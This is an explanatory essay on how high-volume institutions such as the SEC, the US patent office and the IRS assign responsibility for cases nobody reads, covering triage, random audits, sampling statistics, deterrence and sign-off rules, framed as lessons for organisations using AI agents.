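# Responsibility when no one reads everything: lessons from high-volume bureaucracies for AI agents

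## Responsibility when there are more cases than readers

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock and bond markets, has just under 300 people to review disclosures from more than 7,400 companies, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025). That is about 25 companies per staff member, and each company files annual and quarterly reports, plus an announcement whenever something important happens. The staff read some filings closely, some in part and many not at all. Investors also rely on the unread filings, and someone has to be responsible when one of them is false.

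Many institutions, including patent offices, tax authorities and army supply systems, take in more cases than their staff can read. A case is any single item that needs a decision or a check, such as an application, a tax return or a payment. Organisations that use AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions with software tools) have recently begun to face the same problem. The older institutions have had decades, and some of them centuries, to work out who is responsible for the cases no one reads.

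### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a government office pays a pension into the wrong account because a clerk swapped two digits of the account number. In ordinary speech, the clerk, the supervisor, the head of the office and the treasury are all responsible, but each in a different sense. The clerk caused the error. The supervisor had a duty to catch such errors and missed this one. The head of the office has to explain to a committee of parliament what happened. The treasury bears the loss, unless the law lets it recover the money from someone.

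The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A manager who publishes a frank account of a failure, addressed to nobody in particular, is not accountable in this sense, because no one can do anything about it. Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair a harm.

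The differences among the four are clearest when nobody has read the case. A legislature can decide in advance that a certain official will explain, or even pay for, any error in ten million payments, whether or not the official has looked at any of them. It is harder to hold someone who never opened the file responsible for causing the error or failing to prevent it. An official who is blamed for such an error will say they never opened the file, and it is not obvious how good an excuse that is.

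### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called the general difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson argues for judging individuals by what they caused and by whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects two common alternatives, blaming whoever heads the hierarchy and blaming the organisation as a whole, because he thinks both distort what responsibility means.

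Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines several excuses that are common in large offices. One is that someone else would have done the same. This is often true in an organisation, because staff can stand in for one another, but if it excused one person it would excuse all of them, and no one would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in the absence of any other sufficient act. If two inspectors each sign off the same faulty boiler when one signature would have been enough, both signatures count as causes, so neither inspector can use the other's as an excuse.

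People also plead ignorance, which is the excuse that matters for unread cases. Thompson accepts it only where the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. The excuse fails if an executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when a drilling crew has strong reasons to finish fast, even if the executive could not have foreseen the specific mistake. Not having seen a file is therefore a weak defence for someone who knew that nobody was reading the files.

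After an oil spill or a bank failure, investigators can usually find people who made mistakes, but the mistakes tend to look small beside the damage. Thompson proposes making named people responsible for the design of the organisation. They would monitor how it arranges its work and make or recommend changes, and if they neglected this, everyone would know whom to blame. These overseers would need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the knowledge often comes from colleagues they have befriended. Thompson admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved.

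Some philosophers doubt that individual responsibility falls short when people act jointly. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that others have concluded too quickly that it does, mainly because of a faulty method. The dispute may matter less than it seems to for an office with a backlog, because on either view someone has to be able to find out afterwards who did what, and the way the office organises its work can make that easy or nearly impossible. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, similarly blame design decisions when responsibility is lost in public offices that use AI.

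### Patrols and alarms

Whoever is responsible for unread cases needs some way of learning about them. In a 1984 article on how the US Congress oversees federal agencies, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending people into the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it arranges for citizens and interest groups to watch the agencies, for instance by giving them access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court. On this view, Congress was still controlling agencies when it seemed to neglect them. As Magazinnik (2020) summarises the argument in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, legislators prefer fire alarms because interest groups then carry most of the burden, and members of Congress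 can spend their time on what their voters care about.

Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that the groups that raise fire alarms have, by definition, a stake in the agency's decisions, so their reports are not necessarily credible. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, describe the problems with each way Congress can learn what an agency is doing. Monitoring the agency directly takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save. Agency staff know the most but may prefer not to share it. Relying on an outside informant takes less effort than direct monitoring, but the informant may mislead. Congress can still learn from an informant if it has some reason to believe the report, such as knowing that the informant went to some effort or expense to make it, would be penalized for lying, or wants the same outcome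 as Congress. If legislators cannot tell helpful decisions from harmful ones by any of these routes, they effectively give up the power they delegate.

Sometimes, too, no one raises an alarm. An organised industry has the expertise to see how a new rule will affect it, while consumers scattered across the country have to make an effort to find out and may never do so. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* reports that decades of research have still not settled whether Congress really controls agencies by such means.

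### Five practices for cases nobody reads

Triage means sorting cases by expected risk or importance so that limited reading time goes to those that rank highest. An emergency department nurse does this by sending a patient with chest pain straight through while one with a sprained ankle waits. The patient with the sprained ankle is eventually seen, but in an office the lowest-ranked cases may never be read. Staff who leave those cases unread are assuming they are harmless, and triage alone can't test that assumption because the cases that would disprove it are among those nobody opens.

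A random audit is the full examination of cases chosen by chance. At a customs post, for example, a light might turn red at random for one traveller in fifty, and officers would then open all of that traveller's bags. Most smugglers would get through, but the customs service would learn roughly what share of all travellers smuggle, including those it waved past, and no smuggler could count on a green light. An office that takes random audits seriously writes a sampling plan, which is a rule approved in advance that sets which population to sample, how many cases to draw and what follows from the result. Without a plan, the office will always be tempted to stop counting when the numbers look good.

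Strict liability makes a person liable for harm even if they were careful. In many US states, for example, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even after taking every precaution. Applied to unread cases, this rule gives whoever must pay for the bad ones a reason to find them first, at their own expense. A presumption of negligence is a weaker rule that treats a person as at fault unless they prove otherwise. Both rules work only if the harm comes to light, someone traces it to the right person, and that person has the money to pay.

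Signature delegation lets a person bind the organisation by signing, within stated limits. For example, a shop might let its cashiers approve refunds of up to $50 and send larger ones to the manager. More people can then decide cases, so fewer go unread. Each decision also has a name on it, which helps with the problem of many hands, although a signature doesn't prove that the signer read the case.

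The last method is later challenge, which lets affected people contest a decision after the office has made it. A city, for example, checks the photograph behind a parking ticket only when the driver appeals. Later challenge works like a fire alarm, whereas triage and random audits are ways of planning a patrol. An unread case is read if the person it hurts notices the mistake, objects and has the time to pursue it. Mistakes in people's favour rarely come to light this way, because a driver who should have received a ticket but didn't won't report it.

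### What a random sample can show

Of the five, only the random audit measures what is in the unread pile. Let *r* be the share of bad cases in the pile and *n* the number of cases drawn. Each draw misses the bad cases with probability 1 − *r*, so all *n* draws miss them with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one bad case is what remains:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If 1% of cases are bad, a random sample of 300 will include at least one bad case with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This probability is nearly the same whether the sample is drawn from ten thousand cases or ten million, which makes sampling attractive at high volume. But it drops sharply when bad cases are rarer. If only one case in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 300 will include one about 3% of the time, and reaching 95% takes a sample of roughly 30,000.

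If a sample of *n* cases contains no bad ones, the 95% upper bound on the rate *r* of bad cases in the pile is about 3/*n*. We get this by setting (1 − *r*)^*n*, the chance of a clean sample, equal to 5% and solving for *r*. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in twenty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons reporting series of operations without complications to use the formula when *n* is above 30. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it the Rule of Three and describe it as very accurate for large *n*. After 300 clean cases the bound is 1%, which allows for up to 10,000 bad cases in a pile of a million.

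Both formulas assume that the draws are random and independent. An auditor who pulls 300 files from one desk learns only about that desk. Triage does not pick cases at random either, so a tax office that opens 300 suspicious returns and finds 90 of them wrong cannot conclude that 30% of all returns are wrong.

The formulas also assume, optimistically, that readers recognise every bad case they see. If readers miss half of them, the chance of finding at least one in 300 draws when 1% of cases are bad drops from 95% to about 78%, and the upper bound on the rate of bad cases after a clean sample doubles to 2%. The formulas also treat all errors equally, so a $10 error counts as much as a $10 million one.

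### When a penalty deters

An audit may also change what people do before anyone checks. The economist Gary Becker (1968) treated breaking a rule as a choice like any other: a person does it if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write *Y* for the gain from the offence, *p* for the chance of detection and punishment, and *f* for the penalty in money. With *U* for the person's utility, the expected utility of the offence is

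*pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*)

A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome in money, values the offence at *Y* − *pf*. If the honest alternative brings in nothing extra, that person refrains when *pf* is greater than *Y*. With a gain *Y* of $1,000 and an illustrative detection rate *p* of 0.4%, or one offence in 250, the penalty *f* that cancels the gain is $1,000 / 0.004 = $250,000.

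In Becker's model, risk-neutral offenders respond only to *pf*, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. An office short of readers could therefore halve the chance of detection, double the penalty, and save on detection without changing the number of offences. Taken to its extreme, this would mean catching almost nobody and ruining the few who are caught. Becker thought the saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to combine severe punishments with low odds of capture.

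But the evidence available to Becker suggested that the probability of punishment deters more than its severity. People with experience of the courts commonly held this view, and early studies of seven felonies, using data from US states, usually supported it. In Becker's model, this means that offenders like risk rather than being neutral toward it. Someone who likes risk is deterred less by a 0.4% chance of losing $250,000 than by a 40% chance of losing $2,500, although the average loss is $1,000 either way.

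The condition also depends on things an office cannot take for granted. Offenders act on the odds as they see them, so an audit no one has heard of deters no one. The penalty must also be collectable. A fine can take at most $20,000 from a person who has only $20,000, and a 0.4% chance of losing that is an expected loss of $80, far less than the gain. Finally, the offender must gain something from the offense. The clerk who swapped two digits gained nothing. The threat of a penalty might make the clerk type more carefully, but Becker's condition cannot be used to work out how large that penalty would have to be.

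## Patent offices: limited reading time, graded authority to sign, and later challenge

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for up to 20 years. Someone at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) reads every application, unlike at the securities regulator, but the time for each one is limited. An examiner has about 20 hours on average to understand the invention, search for earlier work that resembles it and deal with the applicant's replies.

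### From application to decision

A patent application describes the invention and sets out its claims, which define what the patent would cover. *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the application is examined. Contractors classify it by technology, and it goes to an examiner who knows that field. The examiner checks that the law allows patents on this type of invention, that the invention is new, that it would not have been obvious to a skilled person, and that the application explains it clearly. Newness and obviousness take the most work because the examiner has to search the "prior art", meaning earlier patents, scientific articles and other published material. This search can take half of the 20 hours.

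The examiner then sends a first "office action", a letter that allows or rejects the claims. The applicant can argue or amend the claims, and the examiner then looks again and issues a "final" decision, though a rejected applicant can still ask for another round or appeal.

USPTO received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal year 2025, according to its director, Squires (2026). It had 8,944 examiners at the end of the previous year, or about 53 new applications per examiner. The backlog of applications waiting for a first action rose from 576,103 in 2020, according to USPTO's *2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026), to a peak of about 838,000 in January 2025. In April 2026 USPTO announced that first actions were outpacing new applications for the first time in nearly a decade. By August the backlog had fallen to about 756,000, according to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (November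 2026).

But some of the backlog has only moved to later stages of examination. The average wait for a final decision grew by 11% between January 2025 and August 2026. Requests for another round of examination have risen sharply, and Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* links this partly to the progress on new applications. The office wants fewer than 599,000 applications waiting, but GAO thinks it is unlikely to meet that target before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. In the year to August 2026, 7.6% of examiners left, compared with 2.9% in fiscal year 2020.

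### How counts set an examiner's hours

The office controls reading time through a quota. An examiner earns two "counts" per application, 1.25 for the first action and the rest for later steps. The office divides each technology's standard number of hours by a factor that rises with the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale. USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) lists factors of 0.55 at grade 5, 1.0 at grade 12, and 1.35 at grade 14 for examiners with full authority to sign.

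In a GAO example, an examiner gets 16.6 hours for an application about fishing lures and 27.7 for one about satellite communication. If 16.6 is the standard figure for lures, a beginner at grade 5 gets 16.6 / 0.55, or 30.2 hours, which matches GAO's figure for a junior examiner. A senior examiner at grade 14 gets about 12.3 hours.

An examiner can spend 40 hours on an application for a fishing lure, but has to make up the extra time on other applications. The office divides the hours an examiner has earned through counts by the hours worked, and this ratio is a large part of the examiner's performance rating. An examiner who earns 72.7 hours of credit in 69 hours of work scores 105%. Until the autumn of 2025, a score of 95% counted as fully successful, and since then it has taken 100%.

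Examiners told GAO that some applicants have learned to use the quota by filing very broad claims and rewriting them after the first action, when the examiner has little credit left to earn. One examiner described getting four hours for what was by then a new set of claims. Participants in GAO's focus groups, which included nearly 50 randomly selected examiners, also pointed out that the office pays bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality.

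### Lemley's case for not reading closely

In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), the law professor Mark Lemley argued that the office probably shouldn't give its examiners more time. He borrowed the term "rational ignorance" from economics, where ignorance is rational when finding something out costs more than the knowledge is worth.

The argument rests first on how few patents owners ever use against competitors. At the time, owners filed about 1,600 patent lawsuits a year, involving at most 2,000 patents, while the office issued about 150,000 patents a year. Lemley concluded that at most 2% of patents are ever litigated and fewer than 0.2% reach trial. Other owners collect royalties without suing, but nobody knew how many. Lemley estimated that owners either litigate or license for royalties about 5% of patents, and admitted being troubled that such an important number was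 only an estimate. Nearly two-thirds of patents lapse early because their owners stop paying the fees that keep them in force.

When a patent matters, lawyers and technical experts on both sides spend hundreds or even thousands of hours examining whether it is valid, far more than an examiner could. In cases that reached a final judgment on validity, courts had held 46% of patents invalid. Lemley took this as a sign that examiners miss a good deal in 18 hours, but not as a reason to give all examiners more time.

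Lemley then assumed that doubling the 18 hours would raise the cost of getting a patent by half, counting both the office's fees and the applicants' lawyers. After allowing for fewer applications, that came to an extra $1.52 billion a year. If the extra reading stopped 10% of patents, it would save 10% of the $2.62 billion that companies spent each year on litigation and licensing, or $262 million. Even if it stopped 46% of patents, the share that courts strike down, it would save $1.21 billion, which is still less than the added cost.

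Lemley also asks the reader to imagine a full trial, of perhaps a thousand hours, for every application. Nearly everyone would call that absurd, so they already accept some ignorance at the patent office and disagree only about how much. On this view, owners pick out one patent in fifty as worth a close reading when they sue, and the defendants have every reason to pay for that reading.

### What examiners do with less time

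Lemley had to guess what examiners would do with more hours. Frakes and Wasserman, who are also law professors, estimated it from promotions. Each step up the pay scale cuts an examiner's hours per application by between 7% and 13%, so an examiner at grade 14 gets about half the time of one at grade 7. For applications about artificial intelligence, the allowance drops from 45.1 hours to 23.4.

Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their careers, because those who stay and rise may differ from those who leave, and controlled for years of experience. Within each unit the office assigns applications largely at random, so newly promoted examiners do not start receiving better inventions. Between grade 7 and grade 14, grant rates rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method. They estimate that if every examiner were given the same hours as a grade 7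 examiner, the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or nearly a fifth.

The longer an examiner stays at one grade, with the hours unchanged, the lower the grant rate gets, which suggests that examiners do not simply become more generous with experience. To test whether hurried examiners are right to grant more and slower ones turn down good inventions, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan. The foreign offices were about 7 percentage points less likely to allow an invention if a grade 14 examiner had granted the US patent than if a grade 7 examiner had, so the additional patents do seem to be weaker.

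Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, then redid Lemley's calculation and reached the opposite result. They used 3.9 million applications from 2001 to 2017 and records of later lawsuits and of challenges at the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the USPTO's own tribunal.

| If examiners had twice the hours | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Patents granted | 10% fewer | 27% fewer |
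| Extra cost per year | $1.52 billion, including applicants' lawyers | $660 million, examiners only |
| Saved on disputes per year | $262 million | $603 million |
| Saved on applicants' lawyers per year | nothing | $301 million |

The savings of $904 million exceed the cost of $660 million. Discounting future savings at 7% a year instead of 3% lowers them to about $803 million, which is still more than the cost. Without the $301 million in the last row, however, doubling the hours would cost slightly more than it saves. That figure rests on Frakes and Wasserman's estimate that examiners with more time would need 0.56 fewer rounds of letters per application, since a rushed rejection often leads to another round. Lemley, by contrast, expected careful examiners to raise more objections and so increase legal bills.

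A review on the legal website Jotwell calls these the most evidence-based estimates so far but lists several reasons they could be wrong. Examiners' behavior just before and after a promotion may not show how they would act with twice the time, and the office might not be able to hire enough new examiners of the same quality. The second concern has grown since the review because the office is now struggling to keep its current examiners.

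### Patents that no one challenges

Both sums include spending on lawyers and examiners but omit any harm a bad patent does when nobody sues over it. Lemley's assumptions about that harm differ from those of Frakes and Wasserman.

Lemley thinks the harm is small because more than half of all patents do nothing, except perhaps make their owners feel good. Other owners use theirs to impress investors or advertise a product, and sophisticated investors know how little a patent proves. Frakes and Wasserman argue that a bad patent can do harm without a lawsuit, by keeping a competitor out of a market and prices high, or by discouraging someone from building on an idea that should have been free to use. They don't estimate the size of these harms, so if they are right, $904 million understates the value of careful examination.

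Litigation records can't settle the disagreement, because they omit small companies that read a patent and quietly drop their product. Lemley's 2% is a good guide to where bad patents do harm only if the people they hurt usually end up in court or in negotiations.

### Who may sign

*Ensuring reliable and durable patents* (Evans and Spyrou, 2025) describes the stages by which the USPTO grants examiners the authority to send out their decisions. New examiners begin with formal training, which the office is shortening to about eight weeks, and then work on real applications under a supervisor. They cannot sign their own office actions, so a supervisor or a primary examiner (one with full authority) reviews and signs each one.

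To gain signing authority, an examiner takes a 40-hour course in patent law and evidence, earns certificates in legal competency and negotiation, and then enters a programme that lasts about 18 months. During that time, reviewers closely check at least 34 of the examiner's office actions. The examiner first gains partial authority, which is enough to sign an ordinary first rejection, for instance, but the office's examining manual still requires a primary examiner to sign allowances and final rejections. An examiner who gains full authority becomes a primary examiner and can sign these too.

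The line is in a sensible place, because a mistaken first rejection delays the applicant somewhat and adds some legal fees, but the next round can correct it. The owner of a patent that was allowed by mistake can use it against anyone.

Oddly, patent examiners get less time to read each application as they gain the authority to sign alone. In Frakes and Wasserman's figures, grade 14 examiners completed about 255,000 of the 430,000 applications the office finished each year, with roughly half the hours per application that a grade 7 examiner gets. Promotion brings both less time and less supervision, and either could explain why senior examiners grant more patents. Time looks like the better explanation, because 5.6 points of the 7-point gap in the foreign comparison had already appeared by grade 12, before examiners receive even partial authority to sign.

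### The sign-off rule of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the USPTO took back part of this authority by requiring supervisors to review every first action by examiners with partial or full authority before the office mailed it. The "streamlined" review covered only the independent claims (those that do not build on another claim) and any others the examiner meant to allow. The office said it wanted more attention to quality at the earliest stage of examination.

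Going by Frakes and Wasserman's older figures, examiners in grades 14 and 15 alone handle about 62% of applications, so the rule meant that most first actions now had to go through a supervisor. Supervisors already reviewed the work of junior examiners, and at the same time the office doubled the number of in-depth reviews they had to do for every examiner.

*Squires Hits Pause On Unpopular Examiner Sign-Off Policy* (Schliep, 2026) reports that examination staff disliked the policy from the start. Squires suspended it with immediate effect in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Boss Scraps ‘Unacceptable’ Examination Initiative* (2026) reports that morale was flagging and that Squires told a large group of supervisors he was responding to their feedback.

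Morale is a fair reason to drop a rule, but it isn't evidence of whether the extra signature caught many errors. The office had applied the rule to all senior examiners at once, so it had no similar group to compare them with. If it had tried the rule in a randomly chosen half of its units, it could have compared both errors and delays. GAO had already found in 2025 that the USPTO did not evaluate the outcomes of seven of 14 pilot programmes.

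The rule also made it less clear who was responsible for a first action. The examiner had studied the whole application and the supervisor only some of the claims, yet both had approved the letter. Dennis Thompson's reasoning implies that neither could use the other's approval as an excuse. A supervisor with a stack of such letters might still be tempted to assume the examiner was right.

### Checking a sample of the work

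The office also checks samples of its examiners' work in two ways. In one, supervisors do in-depth reviews of each examiner's work, at least two per quarter until October 2025 and at least four since then. GAO found that, as of early 2025, these reviews probably overstated the quality of the work, because supervisors did not have to choose cases at random and could leave some of the errors they found out of the examiner's rating.

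An examiner could pass even when every reviewed action contained a clear error, because the office divided the number of reviews with a clear error by all the office actions the examiner had issued that year. This treated the actions nobody had reviewed as free of errors. Eight reviews a year covered about 6% of an examiner's actions, so an examiner who got all eight wrong had an error rate of about 6%.

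A separate unit, the Office of Patent Quality Assurance, draws its cases at random under a proper sampling plan. Evans and Spyrou explain that 5,900 reviews would give a margin of error of half a percentage point for the office as a whole. But managers also want to compare technology centers, the groups into which the office divides its examiners. The unit needs 656 reviews from the smallest center to measure it to within 1.5 points. That center produces 8% of all office actions, so a proportional sample needs 656 / 0.08 = 8,200 reviews in total. The unit also wants to study rejections for unpatentable subject matter, which appear in only about 7% of actions, so it raised the total to 12,000.

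In fiscal year 2024, the reviewers found that 93.2% of the work complied with the rule on obviousness, and 95% to 98% with each of the other three requirements. GAO reports that only 84% met all four in fiscal year 2023, about what one would expect if the errors were unrelated. About one case in six had at least one fault, yet the office had no target for the share of work that met all four.

The true rate may be higher, because reviewers ask whether the examiner's decision was reasonable, not whether they would have made the same one, and the examiner's technology center can contest a finding and sometimes get it dropped. Courts find about 40% of litigated patents invalid, according to a study that GAO cites. That figure doesn't describe patents in general either, because defendants are more likely to fight a patent that looks weak and to pay for a licence on a strong one.

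The office also surveys its customers, and in 2025, 56% of them rated the quality of examination as good or excellent and 7% as poor or very poor. But these customers are firms and companies that file many applications, and an applicant has little reason to complain about a patent the office should have refused. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, which Law360's *Squires Confirms PTAB Judges Will Resume Institution Calls* covered, Squires faced questions about whether the office had sacrificed quality to get through its backlog.

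### Challenging a patent after the grant

US courts presume that an issued patent is valid. A defendant must prove it invalid by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. The presumption gives considerable weight to about 20 hours of an examiner's reading. Lemley thought courts were wrong to defer to the patent office, because the two sides in a lawsuit spend much more time on the question than an examiner does.

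Lawsuits are also expensive. In Lemley's figures, the median cost of going through trial and appeal was $1.5 million for each side. In 2011 Congress created cheaper procedures at the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, mainly inter partes review, in which a challenger tries to show that earlier patents or publications disclosed the invention or made it obvious. The challenger files a petition, the office decides whether to start a review, and if it does, a panel of administrative patent judges normally rules on the patent.

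Lately the office has started far fewer reviews. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2024 it accepted 58% to 68% of petitions each year (Kass, 2026, *Squires' Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty At PTAB*). In 2025 the acting director, Coke Stewart, added new grounds for refusing petitions, including that the owner of an older patent may have "settled expectations" that nobody will contest it. Squires, who became director that autumn, took over from the judges the decision on whether a petition's arguments were strong enough. By May 2026 the acceptance rate under Squires was 25.9%. Challengers responded by filing fewer petitions, with only 51 in the first three months of 2026 compared with 135 in December 2024 alone.

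Acceptance no longer guaranteed that a review would lead to a lasting decision, either. Squires reversed course on 24 reviews after first finding them worthy of a decision on the merits. In one dispute, over a patent on lottery tickets, the judges had already ruled for the challenger when Squires threw out their decision and ended the case.

In a letter explaining the change, USPTO (2025) argued for "a single line of authority". It reasoned that the director should be accountable for deciding which challenges go ahead, because the President appoints the director and the Senate confirms the appointment. The argument has some merit, since everyone knew whom to blame for a refusal, which is harder when many panels of judges make the decisions. But the case for quick examination depends on people being able to contest a bad patent later at a bearable price, and the office was making that harder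 while it pressed examiners to work faster. *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the office has since partly reversed the change, with panels of judges again deciding from 16 November 2026 whether a petition is strong enough to go ahead.

### One signature on thousands of forms

Applicants and their lawyers sign papers too, and the office relies on those signatures even though it cannot check most of them. Its rules require each person to enter their own signature. On electronic papers, a signature can be just a name typed between two slashes.

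In October 2022, USPTO contacted a registered practitioner, a person licensed to represent applicants, whose signature appeared on many forms certifying that applicants were "micro entities", which pay lower fees. The practitioner cooperated, and USPTO concluded that someone else had been using the signature. In October 2024, it ended proceedings in roughly 3,100 applications. USPTO later reported that it had terminated more than 3,416 over false signatures.

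An examiner could have spent 200 hours on any one of these applications without finding the forgery, since a typed name looks the same whoever types it. The number of forms with the same name on them revealed it. Checking for this takes little work, even for an office with too few readers, because a computer can count signatures without anyone opening a file.

Terminating the applications was more controversial. Almost all the applicants were Chinese companies, and Crouch points out in *USPTO Terminates Thousands of Chinese-Origin Patent Applications Due to Forged Attorney/Agent Signatures* that many may have known nothing about the forgery. Some had worked through Chinese lawyers who chose the offending firm years earlier and had used it for some time without trouble. A lawyer for one applicant told Crouch that termination without any remedy went too far.

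The result resembles strict liability, and it gives applicants a reason to find out who is actually handling their case. Kathi Vidal, then the USPTO's director, called the order a warning to make sure that one's representative is licensed, and the office publishes a list of those who are. But the practitioner named on the forms in this case was registered, so an applicant who checked the list would have found nothing wrong.

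## Tax authorities: matching, risk scores and random audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, processed almost 162.8 million individual income tax returns in fiscal year 2025, according to *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (WICPA, 2026). It closed 497,621 audits of all types of returns that year. Patent examiners at least open every application, but at the IRS, computers check some lines of every return and people examine only a few returns.

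### From signature to notice

US taxpayers work out their own tax, or pay a preparer to do it, and sign the return under penalties of perjury. They declare that they have examined it and that, as far as they know, it is true, correct and complete. Willfully signing a return that one does not believe to be true is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison, but few people are punished for it. In fiscal 2025 the IRS completed only 1,085 criminal investigations of tax crimes involving legal income, according to *Compliance presence*, a chapter of its annual data book.

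The signature establishes in advance who is responsible for the figures on a return, though it gives the IRS no evidence that they are right. A taxpayer who later claims not to have read the return has to explain why they declared that they had.

The IRS next matches returns against reports from employers and banks of what they paid each person. It received almost 4.6 billion such reports in fiscal 2024, according to IRS (2025). If a bank pays a customer $800 in interest and the customer leaves it off the return, a computer finds the difference a few months after filing season, and the IRS writes to the customer proposing more tax. The customer can then pay or explain the difference.

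This program closed 987,460 cases in fiscal 2025 and added $5.9 billion in tax, or about $6,000 per case. A related program uses the same third-party reports to draft returns for people who never filed one, and it closed another 592,773 cases. There were about half as many audits as matching cases, but examiners recommended $26.8 billion in extra tax, or roughly $54,000 per audit.

Unlike the other methods for unread cases, matching covers everybody, but it works only where someone else has reported the same number. No one else tells the IRS what a plumber's customers paid in cash, or how much of a car's mileage was for business. The IRS projects that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time for tax year 2022, and Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) notes that $539 billion of that came from returns that understated the tax.

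### The Discriminant Function

To find errors that matching misses, the IRS gives returns a risk score called the Discriminant Function, or DIF. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, explains the score in *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019). The IRS first sorts returns into classes by income and type, such as returns with and without a business. Within each class, a formula combines lines from the return and ratios between them into a score. A high score means that an audit would probably change the tax significantly.

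The score does not show which line is wrong, so experienced examiners screen the high-scoring returns. They drop those with an innocent explanation and, on the rest, mark the items an auditor should look at. A manager in a field office then decides whether to assign each remaining return to an auditor or drop it.

According to GAO's *IRS Return Selection* (2015), 1,552,714 of about 145 million individual returns scored above the threshold in fiscal 2013. Examiners reviewed 151,836 of these and forwarded 138,886, and managers selected 77,446 for audit. Nobody read about nine in ten of the returns above the threshold, and only 5% were selected for a field audit by this route.

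The IRS divides this work so no one person controls it. The examiner who screens a return cannot audit it later, and managers recheck about 10% of the screened returns. But GAO also found that when a field manager dropped a high-scoring return, the office required the manager's stamp and not a reason, so someone looking into a complaint years later could find out who had dropped the return but not why.

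GAO held focus groups with the staff who make these choices and asked them what fair selection meant. Some said they should ignore where a taxpayer lived. Others wanted to consider location, because a rent that looks implausible in one town may be normal in another. The IRS had promised fairness in its mission statement but had not defined it for selection. It agreed to GAO's recommendations to define it and to fix the gaps in its records.

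### Who gets audited now

Audit rates rise steeply at the highest incomes. For tax year 2021, the latest year closed to most new audits, the IRS examined 0.9% of individual returns with income between $1 million and $5 million, 3.9% between $5 million and $10 million, and 6.6% at $10 million or more. Across all individual returns for tax years 2015 to 2023, it had examined about 0.36% by the end of fiscal 2025, according to Sam Brotman's *IRS Audit Statistics 2026*, a law firm's compilation of IRS data. That share will rise a little because the IRS can still audit the recent years.

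In the same compilation, the yearly audit rate for people with incomes up to $25,000 is about 4 in 1,000, slightly above the overall average. Most of these audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers that is larger for those with children. The IRS conducts them by mail and usually asks about one thing, such as where a child lives.

The IRS hired thousands of auditors and collectors in 2024 with extra money from Congress, then lost even more of them in 2025. The agency as a whole shrank from about 102,000 employees to 74,000 during 2025, as Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS* reports. Taxgirl gives these figures from a TIGTA report of August 2026:

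| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Audits of partnerships started | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |

By January 2026 the figure in the first row had fallen to 17,517. The division that audits small businesses and the self-employed stopped opening audits in March 2025 and did not resume before the fiscal year ended, because it did not know what staff it would have. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals than the year before, and 27% fewer of those with incomes above $400,000.

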